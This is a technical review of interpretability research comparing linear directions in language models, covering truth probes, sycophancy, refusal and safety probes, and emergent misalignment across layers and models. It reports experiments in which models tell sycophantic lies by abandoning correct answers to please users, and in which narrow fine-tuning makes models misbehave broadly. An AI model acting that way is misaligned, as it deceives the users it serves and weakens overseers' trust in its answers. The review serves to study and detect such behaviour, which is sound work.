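The main experiments in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* use Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and five types of truth: definitional (a triangle has three sides), empirical (water boils at 100°C at sea level), logical, fictional (facts within a story) and ethical. Gemini 3 Pro wrote about 1,200 statements for each of the first four types, including true statements and varied false versions of them. The 4,000 short ethical examples come from an existing dataset.

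To collect sycophantic lies, they first asked the model multiple-choice science questions from the MMLU exam benchmark. They then repeated the questions, adding the biography of an expert user who stated a preferred answer. A reply counts as a sycophantic lie if the model abandons its own answer for the user's, which happened 8.5% of the time. In the matching honest example, the user prefers the answer the model had given on its own. The model agrees with the user in both cases, so a probe can't tell them apart by detecting agreement.

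In another dataset, expectation-inverted, the user asks the model to pretend to be a dishonest person making statements about the world. True statements then go against what the user expects and are labeled as lies.

The researchers trained logistic-regression probes on activations averaged over the reply at layer 33 of 80. Every probe had an AUROC above 0.95 on the type of data it was trained on. Probes also transferred well among the five truth types. For example, a probe trained on definitional truth had an AUROC of 0.99 on empirical truth. But on sycophantic and expectation-inverted lying, the same probes were close to chance, with an AUROC of about 0.55.

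The probe trained on expectation-inverted lying had an AUROC of 0.28 on the truth types. Reversing its sign would give 0.72, so the probe carries information about literal truth, but with the opposite label.

In the simple model above, sycophantic minus genuine agreement is −2T, so truth probes should detect sycophantic lies perfectly. They fail, so a single direction T does not describe truth in both settings. The reply format may explain part of this. The truth-type replies are mostly whole statements, while the sycophancy replies name a lettered option whose truth depends on the question. Testing the truth probes on right and wrong lettered answers, without any user opinion, would separate the effect of format from the effect of sycophancy.

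The choice of layer also favours the truth types, because the researchers picked layer 33 based on transfer among those types. A gap between what is true and what the model believes is a less likely explanation, because the results were about the same when the researchers kept only questions the model had originally answered correctly.

### Why poor transfer does not rule out a shared direction

A single probe trained on all the datasets did about as well on each as the best individual probe. A two-dimensional example can show how this is possible even though the individual probes transfer so badly.

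Suppose that honest and dishonest replies differ in mean activation by (1, 1) on a factual task and by (1, −1) on a sycophancy task. Within each class, let the activations vary with a standard deviation of 0.2 in every direction. The best probe for each task points along that task's difference, so the two probes are orthogonal, and each has an AUROC of exactly 0.5 on the other task. But the probe (1, 0) separates the class means by five standard deviations on both tasks, for an AUROC above 0.999. A shared direction can therefore exist even when the two probes have a cosine of zero and completely fail to transfer.

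The same example also weakens the evidence from the joint probe, because (1, 0) is half the sum of the two task-specific differences. If the differences for several tasks are linearly independent, some probe gives the honest class a higher average score on every task, even if the tasks have nothing in common. With about ten datasets in 8,192 dimensions, such a probe almost certainly exists, and it will work well if the noise is low enough. A stronger test would leave one kind of dishonesty out of the training data. A probe for a general direction should still detect that kind, while a mixture of task-specific directions probably would not.

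The expectation-inverted data makes the joint probe's success somewhat more informative. If the model represented literal truth along the same direction in this data as in ordinary statements, and nothing else differed between the classes, the class differences in the two datasets would be exact opposites and no linear probe could work on both. The instruction to pretend must therefore change how the model represents true and false statements.

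### Erasing and steering truth directions

The researchers also looked for general and specific directions by repeated erasure, starting with probes trained on all datasets. The first five directions all worked well across the datasets, and the first had accuracies between 0.85 and 1.00. They then removed further directions shared by smaller groups of datasets and trained probes on one dataset at a time. Most of these probes worked on their own dataset and were near chance on the others. The number of rounds depends on the coordinates, so the existence of several general directions is more meaningful than their number.

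A second experiment used LEACE, which removes all linear information about a label while changing the activations as little as possible. After one truth type was erased, new probes could no longer detect it, but probes trained on the other types still detected those types almost perfectly. Transfer between types remained good for some pairs and failed for others. Some groups of types therefore share directions, but the types do not all rely on one common direction.

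The researchers estimated the size of these groups by fitting a model in which each subspace belongs to a particular set of datasets. The largest subspaces belonged to sets of three to six datasets. The fit penalises the total size of the subspaces but counts a shared subspace only once, which favours shared subspaces over specific ones. The patchy transfer is therefore better evidence than the fitted sizes.

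The steering experiment used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and 1,024 factual questions, each with a correct answer and a wrong answer of the same kind, such as another person's name. It measured how much adding a direction at layer 15 changed the log-probability of the correct answer minus that of the wrong one. The domain-specific directions raised this difference by 0.05 on average, while the general direction lowered it by 0.07. The direction specific to sycophancy lowered it more than the general direction did.

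These effects are small. A change of 0.05 multiplies the odds of the correct answer against the wrong one by about 1.05. The changes were about twice as large on the questions where the model was already most confident. All the directions are probe weights, which can steer poorly even when they detect a concept well. The questions contain no user opinions, so the experiment does not test whether the sycophancy direction controls sycophancy. The researchers suggest that the general direction may be a mixture of specific ones, useful for monitoring but not for steering. Their steering results fit this explanation, but most of the specific directions are helpful, so the mixture should be harmful only if the harmful ones, such as the sycophancy direction, outweigh the rest.

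### Before and after post-training

The same paper compares chat models with their base models. Probes trained on the four truth types other than ethics had an AUROC of 0.74 on sycophantic lying in the base versions of both Llama-3.3-70B and Llama-3.1-8B. In the chat versions, the AUROC fell to 0.62 and 0.59 respectively. The researchers conclude that post-training moves sycophantic lying away from other kinds of falsehood, and suggest this may help explain why chat models are more sycophantic.

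The result depends partly on how strongly the probes were regularized. In two Qwen2.5 models, the difference between base and chat appeared only when the logistic regression penalty was 10,000 times stronger than in the main experiments.

Behavioural evidence also complicates the explanation. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) measured sycophancy at each training stage of three open models. The table gives the range across the three models.

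| Type of sycophancy | Base models | Final models |
|---|---|---|
| Dropping a correct answer after pushback | 59–78% | 43–68% |
| Agreeing with the user's opinions | 71–72% | 92–94% |
| Protecting the user's self-image | 41–53% | 74–87% |

The first type is the closest to sycophantic lying, and it became less common in all three models, including Tülu 3 8B, which starts from a Llama 3.1 base model. Base models may drop correct answers out of inconsistency rather than deference to the user, so the decline doesn't show that post-training reduces deference. But a larger angle between truth and sycophantic lying does not by itself explain why a model more often lies to please users.

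### Sycophantic agreement, genuine agreement and praise

Vennemeyer and colleagues measured the angle between sycophantic and genuine agreement at every layer of Qwen3-30B. The raw cosine is about 0.99 in layers 2 to 10, drops to about 0.07 at layer 25, and rises moderately from layer 30. They interpret this as a general agreement signal that later splits into two separate representations.

The simple model with T and A gives another explanation. The direction for sycophantic agreement is proportional to −T + A and the direction for genuine agreement to T + A, so their cosine is

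(‖A‖² − ‖T‖²) / (‖A‖² + ‖T‖²).

This cosine is 0.99 when A is about 14 times as long as T, and 0.07 when they are nearly the same length. A fixed agreement direction and a truth component that grows through the early and middle layers would therefore produce the same fall in the cosine. At layer 25, the direction for sycophantic agreement would then have a cosine of about −0.7 with truth. Sycophantic agreement would be a combination of agreement and falsehood, and so would not be independent of honesty. Vennemeyer and colleagues leave the relation to honesty open, but their datasets label both agreement and truth, so researchers could use them to measure it.

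Vennemeyer and colleagues' steering experiments showed highly selective effects. Averaged over the layers of Qwen3-30B, steering towards sycophantic agreement changed its rate by 16.6 percentage points and changed the most affected other behaviour by only 1.0. But a single agreement direction could have produced the same pattern, because they steered sycophantic agreement up and genuine agreement down, and the unsteered model already agreed with almost no false claims and nearly all true ones. Adding the direction could barely raise agreement with true claims, and subtracting it could barely lower agreement with false ones.

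A test on harder questions is less vulnerable to this problem, because the unsteered model's replies agreed with the user's misinformation 49.8% of the time. Steering still had an intended effect 4.5 times as large as the largest side effect for sycophantic agreement, and 2.9 times as large for genuine agreement. Selective steering would also be compatible with the simple model, in which adding −T + A makes the language model more inclined both to agree and to say something false. These tendencies reinforce each other when the user is wrong and cancel out when the user is right.

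Vennemeyer and colleagues treat all praise in their data as sycophantic, because there is no ground truth for whether praise is sincere. The low cosines between praise and both kinds of agreement therefore don't measure how dishonest flattery relates to honesty.

Buchan tried to reduce sycophancy in Llama-3-8B-Instruct with a steering vector built only from the contrast between agreement and disagreement. Without steering, the model agreed with both sides of some debates, such as whether cats or dogs are better. Steering towards disagreement at layer 8 reduced agreement on such topics by 89%, but it also reduced agreement with true statements, such as that the Earth is round, by 14%.

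Buchan argues that the starting points can't explain the difference between 89% and 14%, because the unsteered model agreed with both kinds of statement about equally often (93% and 96%). But statements with agreement rates near 100% can have very different log-odds. If steering lowers the log-odds of agreement by 5, a statement that starts at 3 falls from 95% to 12%, while one that starts at 15 stays above 99.9%. The difference may simply reflect much higher starting log-odds of agreeing that the Earth is round.

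Even sycophantic agreement may not have a single direction. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn, 2026) compared giving in on facts with giving in on opinions.

| | Gemma-3-12B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Raw cosine between steering vectors | 0.84 | −0.11 |
| AUROC of factual probe on opinions | 0.91 | 0.61 |
| AUROC of opinion probe on facts | 0.87 | 0.70 |

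Honesty can't be strongly opposed to both kinds of sycophancy in Llama. If its cosine with factual sycophancy were −0.9, its cosine with opinion sycophancy could be anywhere from −0.33 to 0.53. A claim about "sycophancy" in general would therefore be wrong for at least one kind. Separating the two also improved steering in Llama, where Baez and colleagues reduced opinion sycophancy to 7% with two vectors, compared with 14% with a combined vector.

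### Direct comparisons of honesty and sycophancy

*Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues, 2026) compares probes for sycophancy and truthful answers in Gemma-3-4B. The sycophancy probes detect when the model drops a correct answer after the user expresses doubt. The raw cosine between the two probes' weights, computed separately for each attention head, averaged −0.22. About a third of the 32 most informative heads were the same for both concepts.

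The cosine of −0.22 suggests mild opposition, since the chance level is about 0.06 with 256 coordinates per head. But probes usually read each head's output before the matrix that writes it to the residual stream. If these probes did, the angle is arbitrary, as it is for value vectors.

Steering gives better evidence that the directions are distinct. Steering towards truthfulness made answers more accurate but hardly changed the share of correct answers that the model abandoned. Steering against sycophancy reduced that share from 40.7% to 34.4%.

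In Genadi and colleagues' main experiment, sycophancy steering raised accuracy after the user's challenge from 42.6% to 53.6%, though they describe its effect on accuracy as minimal. By their figures, only about 5 of those 11 percentage points come from correct answers that the model kept, and the other 6 come from wrong first answers that it corrected. So the sycophancy direction seems to affect accuracy more broadly, and only the truthfulness direction looks selective.

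*Sycophancy as compositions of Atomic Psychometric Traits* (2025) compares sycophancy with personality traits. It reports preliminary cosines between difference-in-means vectors from the middle layers of four models with up to 3 billion parameters. Sycophancy aligns most with extraversion, but it also has a notable and apparently positive correlation with Honesty-Humility. The paper attributes this to modesty, which is part of that trait. The trait also includes sincerity, which should make the correlation less positive, so the cosine is weak evidence about how honesty alone relates to sycophancy.

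Other work on persona vectors, which represent character traits, does not answer this question. *PERSONA* (2026) reports a raw cosine of 0.75 between calm and dependable and −0.71 between calm and careless, and attributes such values to stereotypes in the training text. A negative cosine between honesty and sycophancy might likewise reflect how people write about flatterers.

*Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026) includes a sycophancy vector, computed as a difference in means at layer 16 or 20 of OLMo-3-7B, but no honesty vector. The earliest persona vectors have a cosine of only about 0.3 with their final versions but still steer the finished chat model. Two vectors that promote the same trait can therefore have a cosine of about 0.3.

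### The claim under each inner product

| Source and model | Directions compared | Estimator and reading point | Raw cosine | Intervention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Llama-3.3-70B | Truth and sycophantic lying | Logistic regression, average over reply, layer 33 | Near 0 | Steering, in Llama-3.1-8B |
| Genadi and colleagues, Gemma-3-4B | Truthfulness and dropping correct answers | Logistic regression, individual attention heads | −0.22 | Steering along each |
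| *Sycophancy as compositions of Atomic Psychometric Traits*, four small models | Honesty-Humility and sycophancy | Difference in means, middle layers | Apparently positive | None |

Under the Euclidean inner product, the directions for truth and sycophantic lying are nearly orthogonal in Llama-3.3-70B. But the Euclidean cosine is also near zero for most other pairs of datasets, including definitional and empirical truth, whose probes transfer to each other almost perfectly. The near-zero cosine is therefore not evidence that honesty and sycophancy are separate.

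The covariance-weighted cosine supports the narrower claim that the probes for factual truth and sycophantic lying are close to orthogonal in this chat model, but not in the base models. By the straight-line approximation given earlier, the chat model's AUROC of 0.55 corresponds to a cosine of about 0.09 (85 degrees), and the base models' AUROC of 0.74 to about 0.43 (65 degrees). Two unrelated probes could easily have a cosine as large as 0.09, given the data's low effective dimension. Both cosines are calculated from the transfer results, so they are not separate evidence.

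No one seems to have published a whitened cosine between honesty and sycophancy displacements. The causal inner product is hard to apply because neither concept has suitable word pairs.

The output-sensitivity metric is also untested here. Under the simple model, the cosine between a push towards truth and a push towards agreement, measured with this metric just before the answer, should be close to −1 when the user is wrong, because the two pushes favour opposite answers. It should be close to 1 when the user is right, because they favour the same answer. Averaging the metric over both cases could hide this difference, as in the three-token example.

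## Comparing directions across layers, training stages and models

An inner product takes two vectors from the same space, but refusal directions extracted from two different models belong to different spaces. If both directions are arrays of 4,096 numbers, software will compute a cosine between them, but the result may be meaningless. To compare them, we first need a map that matches vectors in one space to vectors in the other.

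Even when two models have the same width, we need a map between their residual streams to compare their directions. Suppose we copy a model and apply a random rotation Q to the copy's residual stream, with matching changes to the weights. The copy gives the same outputs, but its refusal direction is Qv instead of v, and in 4,096 dimensions the cosine between v and Qv is typically about 0.016 in magnitude. Comparing the two arrays directly would wrongly suggest that the models represent refusal in unrelated ways. The rotation preserves angles within the model, because (Qu)'(Qv) = u'v for any other direction u. So we can compare the angle between refusal and harmfulness across models without a map, but we need one to compare the refusal directions themselves.

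Directions are easier to compare between a fine-tuned model and its parent because fine-tuning starts from the parent's weights. The two models start with the same coordinates, so it is reasonable to treat equal arrays as the same vector as long as training has not changed the weights too much. A model trained from scratch starts from its own random weights, so its coordinates need not correspond to another model's, even if both have the same architecture and training data.

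### Between layers of one model

*On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) computes raw cosines between steering vectors from different layers, arguing that these vectors share a space because the residual stream is additive. The layers do share coordinates, since a vector that layer 10 adds to the stream is still there at layer 30 unless another layer cancels it, and any function-preserving rotation has to be the same at every layer. The cosine is therefore well defined. But a model can represent one concept along different directions at different depths, so a low cosine between vectors from different layers is weak evidence that two concepts differ.

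Oskin (2026), in *Off-Axis, On Purpose*, found that concept directions in 12-layer models with 125 million parameters turned together by about 29 degrees from one layer to the next. A single rotation, fitted to ordinary token activations rather than to the concepts, predicted the new directions with an R² of 0.93, compared with 0.76 for assuming no change. If successive turns are in unrelated directions, the cosine between one concept's directions six layers apart is about (cos 29°)⁶ ≈ 0.45.

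In the study of chain-of-thought faithfulness, three of four steering vectors for Gemma-3-12B had cosines of 0.49 to 0.82 with each other, which is informative because they came from layers ranging from 12 to 41. In another comparison, a vector from layer 3 aligned with none of the vectors for other datasets, but the difference in depth could explain this. Computing every vector at the same layer, as the paper does for a second set of vectors, rules out that explanation.

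### A probe that still works after its direction turns

*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* tests whether a probe trained on a base model still works on models derived from it, which inherit its coordinates. For each of four base models, these successors are the developer's chat model and a reasoning model that DeepSeek fine-tuned on 800,000 samples produced with its larger model R1. The paper trains a logistic-regression probe on each base model to separate the 200 unsafe prompts in the XSTest benchmark from the 250 safe ones, which also use alarming words, as in "How can I kill a Python process?" It then applies the probe unchanged to the successors, always on types of prompt left out of the probe's training.

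The table shows how far the difference in means between unsafe and safe prompts turned, and how much the old probe's AUROC changed.

| Base model | Turn, reasoning model | AUROC change | Turn, chat model | AUROC change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 34.9° | −0.003 | 33.6° | −0.006 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 35.1° | −0.011 | 24.2° | +0.017 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 31.2° | +0.003 | 17.4° | +0.027 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 30.5° | +0.010 | 17.1° | +0.006 |

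The probes had AUROCs of 0.88 to 0.93 on the base models, so their performance barely dropped, and how far the direction rotated did not predict the change in AUROC. On a second benchmark, OR-Bench, where the probes were less accurate to begin with, the changes ranged from −0.015 to +0.053. On the base models, they flagged 29 to 42% of the harmless prompts that sound harmful. After the change of model, the probes are therefore still partly detecting whether a prompt sounds harmful.

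A two-dimensional example shows how a probe can outlast its direction. Suppose that the mean activations on unsafe and safe prompts differ by (2, 0) in the base model, with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction within each class. The probe (1, 0) then has an AUROC of 0.92. The difference can turn by 30 degrees in at least two ways:

- It keeps its length and becomes (1.73, 1). The old probe now sees a gap of 1.73, and its AUROC falls to 0.89.
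- It gains a new component and becomes (2, 1.15). The old probe still sees a gap of 2, so its AUROC stays at 0.92, while a newly trained probe can reach 0.95.

Even the first kind of turn does little damage, and in the second, the successor keeps all the information the old probe uses. The results fit the second kind better, because probes trained on the successors outperformed the base model's probe in all eight cases, by 0.003 to 0.052.

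In both versions of the example, the old probe keeps cos 30°, or 87%, of the separation available to a new one. The paper makes the same calculation for the reasoning models, where the angles predict 82 to 86%, and finds that the old probes kept 88 to 98%. They may have kept more than predicted because the activations vary more in some directions than in others. If the activations in the example varied twice as much along the second axis, the new component would be less useful to a new probe, and the old one would keep 96%. But old probes do not always keep more than the angles predict, since they kept less in two of the four chat models.

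The turn was also not specific to safety. Most of the paper's 38 control directions, built from unrelated labels such as whether a prompt starts with "How", turned by similar amounts in the reasoning models. Other kinds of training may barely move the activations. In a preliminary run, the safety directions of checkpoints trained only by reinforcement learning had a cosine of at least 0.999 with those of their base models.

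These angles come from activations divided by the base model's standard deviations. The paper also reports raw cosines but leaves them uninterpreted because in Qwen2.5-Math-7B they ranged from 0.63 to 0.99 across the eight training sets, even though any two of those sets shared most of their prompts. It attributes this spread to the few very large coordinates that can dominate a raw cosine. One of the eight values came from the last layer, where the software returns activations after the final normalisation, and this difference may explain part of the range. It can't explain all of it, because the raw cosines in Qwen2.5-14B ranged from 0.75 to 1.00 without that problem.

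On average, the raw cosines for the four reasoning models correspond to turns of about 13 to 29 degrees, compared with 30 to 35 degrees after rescaling. So the size of the turn depends on the inner product, even with a sensible map between the models.

Post-training may also affect some concepts more than others. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, 2025) reports that truthfulness directions are very similar in base and post-trained models and work for interventions in both. Refusal directions differ, and those from base models have limited effect in post-trained ones. This is plausible, since developers train chat models to refuse, while a base model can learn from ordinary text to distinguish true statements from false ones.

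### Models trained from scratch

Oskin also compared models trained on the same web text with the same settings but different random seeds. Oskin aligned two models by their read-outs, the directions that turn final activations into token predictions, and then compared their concept directions at every layer. The read-outs agreed well, with an R² of 0.81, but the concept directions were 89.7 degrees apart on average, compared with 91.4 degrees for a random orientation. The same measurement within a single model had a noise floor of about 20 degrees, so noise does not explain the result.

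Oskin calls the orientation of the concept directions a free gauge, meaning a choice that does not affect what the model computes. As evidence, 25 training runs with 13 different fixed rotations inserted halfway through the network reached about the same quality. But this freedom is not an exact symmetry of the transformer, because once the read-outs are aligned, residual connections prevent the middle layers from being rotated separately without changing the outputs. The two models therefore appear to be different solutions to the same task rather than one solution written in two coordinate systems.

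A claim that the refusal direction is universal could mean that some map takes one model's direction to another's, in which case the kind of map matters. It could also mean that refusal makes the same angles with other concepts in every model. It cannot mean that the direction has the same coordinates in separately trained models. Oskin's measurement doesn't test whether the angles match, and the models measured are much smaller than those in most safety research.

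### Whether the angles within each model agree

If the rows of a matrix X are one model's concept directions and the rows of Y are the matching directions in another model, all the lengths and angles agree exactly when XX' = YY'. This is true exactly when some rotation or reflection carries every row of X to the matching row of Y. If the models differ in width, this map is between the subspaces that the directions span. Murphy and Brostow (2026) use this equivalence in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* to explain why a rotation can carry directions between models.

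One study compared 23 base language models from five families. For each word, it computed the vector at a given layer that most increases the model's tendency to produce that word, at that position or later. It then tabulated the cosines between these vectors for each model and compared the tables between models, using a score that is 1 for proportional tables and averages 0 for unrelated ones. Models from different families scored 0.78 in late layers, against 0.002 when the words were shuffled. The vectors act as probe weights, because their dot product with a change in the activations gives the effect of that change on the model's tendency to produce a word. Weighting the vectors by the covariance of the activations raised the score to 0.91.

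Murphy and Brostow also fitted a single rotation between two models on 6,000 words and used it to transfer the vectors of 300 other words. Steering with a transferred vector changed the probabilities of other words much as the receiving model's own vector did, with a rank correlation of 0.78 at middle depth. The best unrestricted linear map reached 0.85. A map fitted only to the unembedding vectors reached just 0.44 to 0.48 in early layers, compared with about 0.85. This is consistent with Oskin's result, since aligning two models at the output need not align them in earlier layers.

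Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues (2026), in *From Stories to Features*, provide evidence closer to safety research. They had language models write 1,000 pairs of stories for each of 1,036 contrasts, such as admitting an error versus hiding it, and computed a difference in means for every contrast in Qwen3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B. For each concept, they ranked its cosines with the other 1,035 concepts and compared the rankings between models. The median rank correlation was 0.987. The cosines themselves were also similar. For example, the group of concepts about honesty and owning up to mistakes had an average cosine with one another of 0.65 in Qwen, 0.62 in Llama and 0.65 in Gemma.

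Some of this agreement may come from the stories, because all three models read the same texts. A classifier that only counted words separated the two sides of a typical contrast with an AUROC of 0.986, so differences in wording could produce similar angles in any model that represents words. Scherbakov and colleagues replaced the 60 most distinctive words for ten contrasts in Qwen and found that eight of the ten directions kept a cosine of at least 0.94 with the original, which suggests that a few characteristic words don't fully explain the agreement. Computing the same table of cosines from word counts alone would show how much of the agreement depends on using a language model.

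*Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities* (2026) finds that differences between concepts match better across models than the concepts' positions. After a rotation, displacements such as the one from "cat" to "dog" had an average cosine of 0.91 between language models, compared with 0.36 for single concepts. This is likely because subtracting one concept from another cancels their common mean.

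Broad patterns of angles thus seem to recur across models, but a particular angle may not. For example, Baez and colleagues' directions for factual and opinion sycophancy were close together in Gemma-3-12B but not in Llama-3.1-8B. Angles may vary less across models when the directions are derived from stories about a concept than when they are derived from a model's own behaviour, which depends on how its developers trained it.

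### Similar directions in misaligned models

A high cosine between models can also mislead. Emergent misalignment occurs when fine-tuning on narrow sets of bad examples, such as insecure code or harmful medical advice, makes a model misbehave on unrelated questions. In *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Soligo, Turner and colleagues proposed that models fine-tuned on different data arrive at similar directions for this misbehaviour. According to *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026), these directions are differences in means, and their cosines were mostly above 0.8.

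Models fine-tuned from the same parent share its coordinates, so cosines between their directions are meaningful. But a high cosine may reflect representations inherited from the parent. If misaligned and aligned answers already differ along some direction in the parent, and fine-tuning changes the activations only a little, the difference in means will be nearly the same in every fine-tuned model, regardless of what caused the misalignment. Computing the direction in the parent on the same answers would provide a baseline.

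Li and colleagues extended the comparison to other training data, including the same content rewritten in another format. They averaged the cosines over layers.

| Parent model | Training data of the two models | Mean cosine |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3.1-32B | Medical advice and financial advice | 0.77 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | Medical advice and insecure code | −0.04 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | Financial advice and insecure code | 0.18 |
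| Qwen2.5-32B | Medical advice and unpopular aesthetic tastes | 0.80 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Medical advice and the same advice written as code | 0.46 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Medical advice and aesthetic tastes written as code | −0.12 |

The cosines follow the format of the training data at least as closely as its harmfulness. For example, the direction for bad medical advice has a higher cosine with the direction for liking out-of-tune recorder solos than with the one for the same medical advice in code. For Olmo, the medical and financial directions agree well, so sampling error is unlikely to explain the low cosines unless the insecure-code direction is especially noisy.

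Testing whether the models depend on a common direction requires interventions. *Actionable Activation Directions for Detecting and Mitigating Emergent Misalignment* (Syed, 2026) reports that Soligo and colleagues took a direction from one fine-tuned Qwen2.5 model and suppressed misbehaviour in others by removing it. This is stronger evidence of a common direction than the cosines, but the result doesn't hold for all training data. When Li and colleagues removed an Olmo model's own direction after training it on bad medical advice, its rate of misaligned answers fell from 4.5% to 1.3%. Removing the insecure-code model's direction instead raised the rate from 4.5% to 15.3%, although the two directions were nearly orthogonal. Removing a random direction would show how much of that increase comes from general disruption.

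Even when a direction transfers between models, the models may produce the misbehaviour in different ways, because different mechanisms could write to the same direction. Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, looked for the mechanism in three fine-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-3B. They copied the output of each of 368 attention heads from the fine-tuned model into the parent, then ranked the heads by how far each one moved the parent's activation towards the misalignment direction. Three heads were in the top five for all three models, whereas three random sets of five would almost never have even one head in common.

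They then replaced the outputs of each model's top five heads with the parent's and measured the share of misaligned answers on nine prompts.

| Training data | No change | Top five heads replaced | Random heads replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial advice | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Extreme sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

Haseeb and Tahir also swapped the outputs of the three common heads between models. On average, the outputs from another model restored 59 to 119% of the effect that the model's own heads had on its preference for misaligned answers. The swaps are much more direct evidence of a partly shared mechanism than similar directions are. However, all three datasets consist of bad advice, the kind of data for which Li and colleagues also found high cosines, so a model trained on insecure code would be a harder test.

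Syed tried to transfer misalignment directions between separately trained models, using Qwen, Gemma, Llama and Ministral models fine-tuned on the same insecure code. Syed measured misbehaviour by counting how many of 115 non-coding prompts each model answered with code. Subtracting a model's own direction reduced this count by between 21 and 51, while subtracting random directions of the same length had little effect in three of the four models.

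Syed fitted a linear map for each ordered pair of models to carry directions from one to the other. Six of the 12 mapped directions reduced the number of answers with code, by 13 to 46. But random or orthogonal directions of the same length worked about as well, so the reductions are not evidence of a shared direction. They don't rule one out either, since Syed fitted the maps on only 115 prompts in spaces with more than a thousand dimensions, far less data than the 6,000 words used for Murphy and Brostow's rotations.
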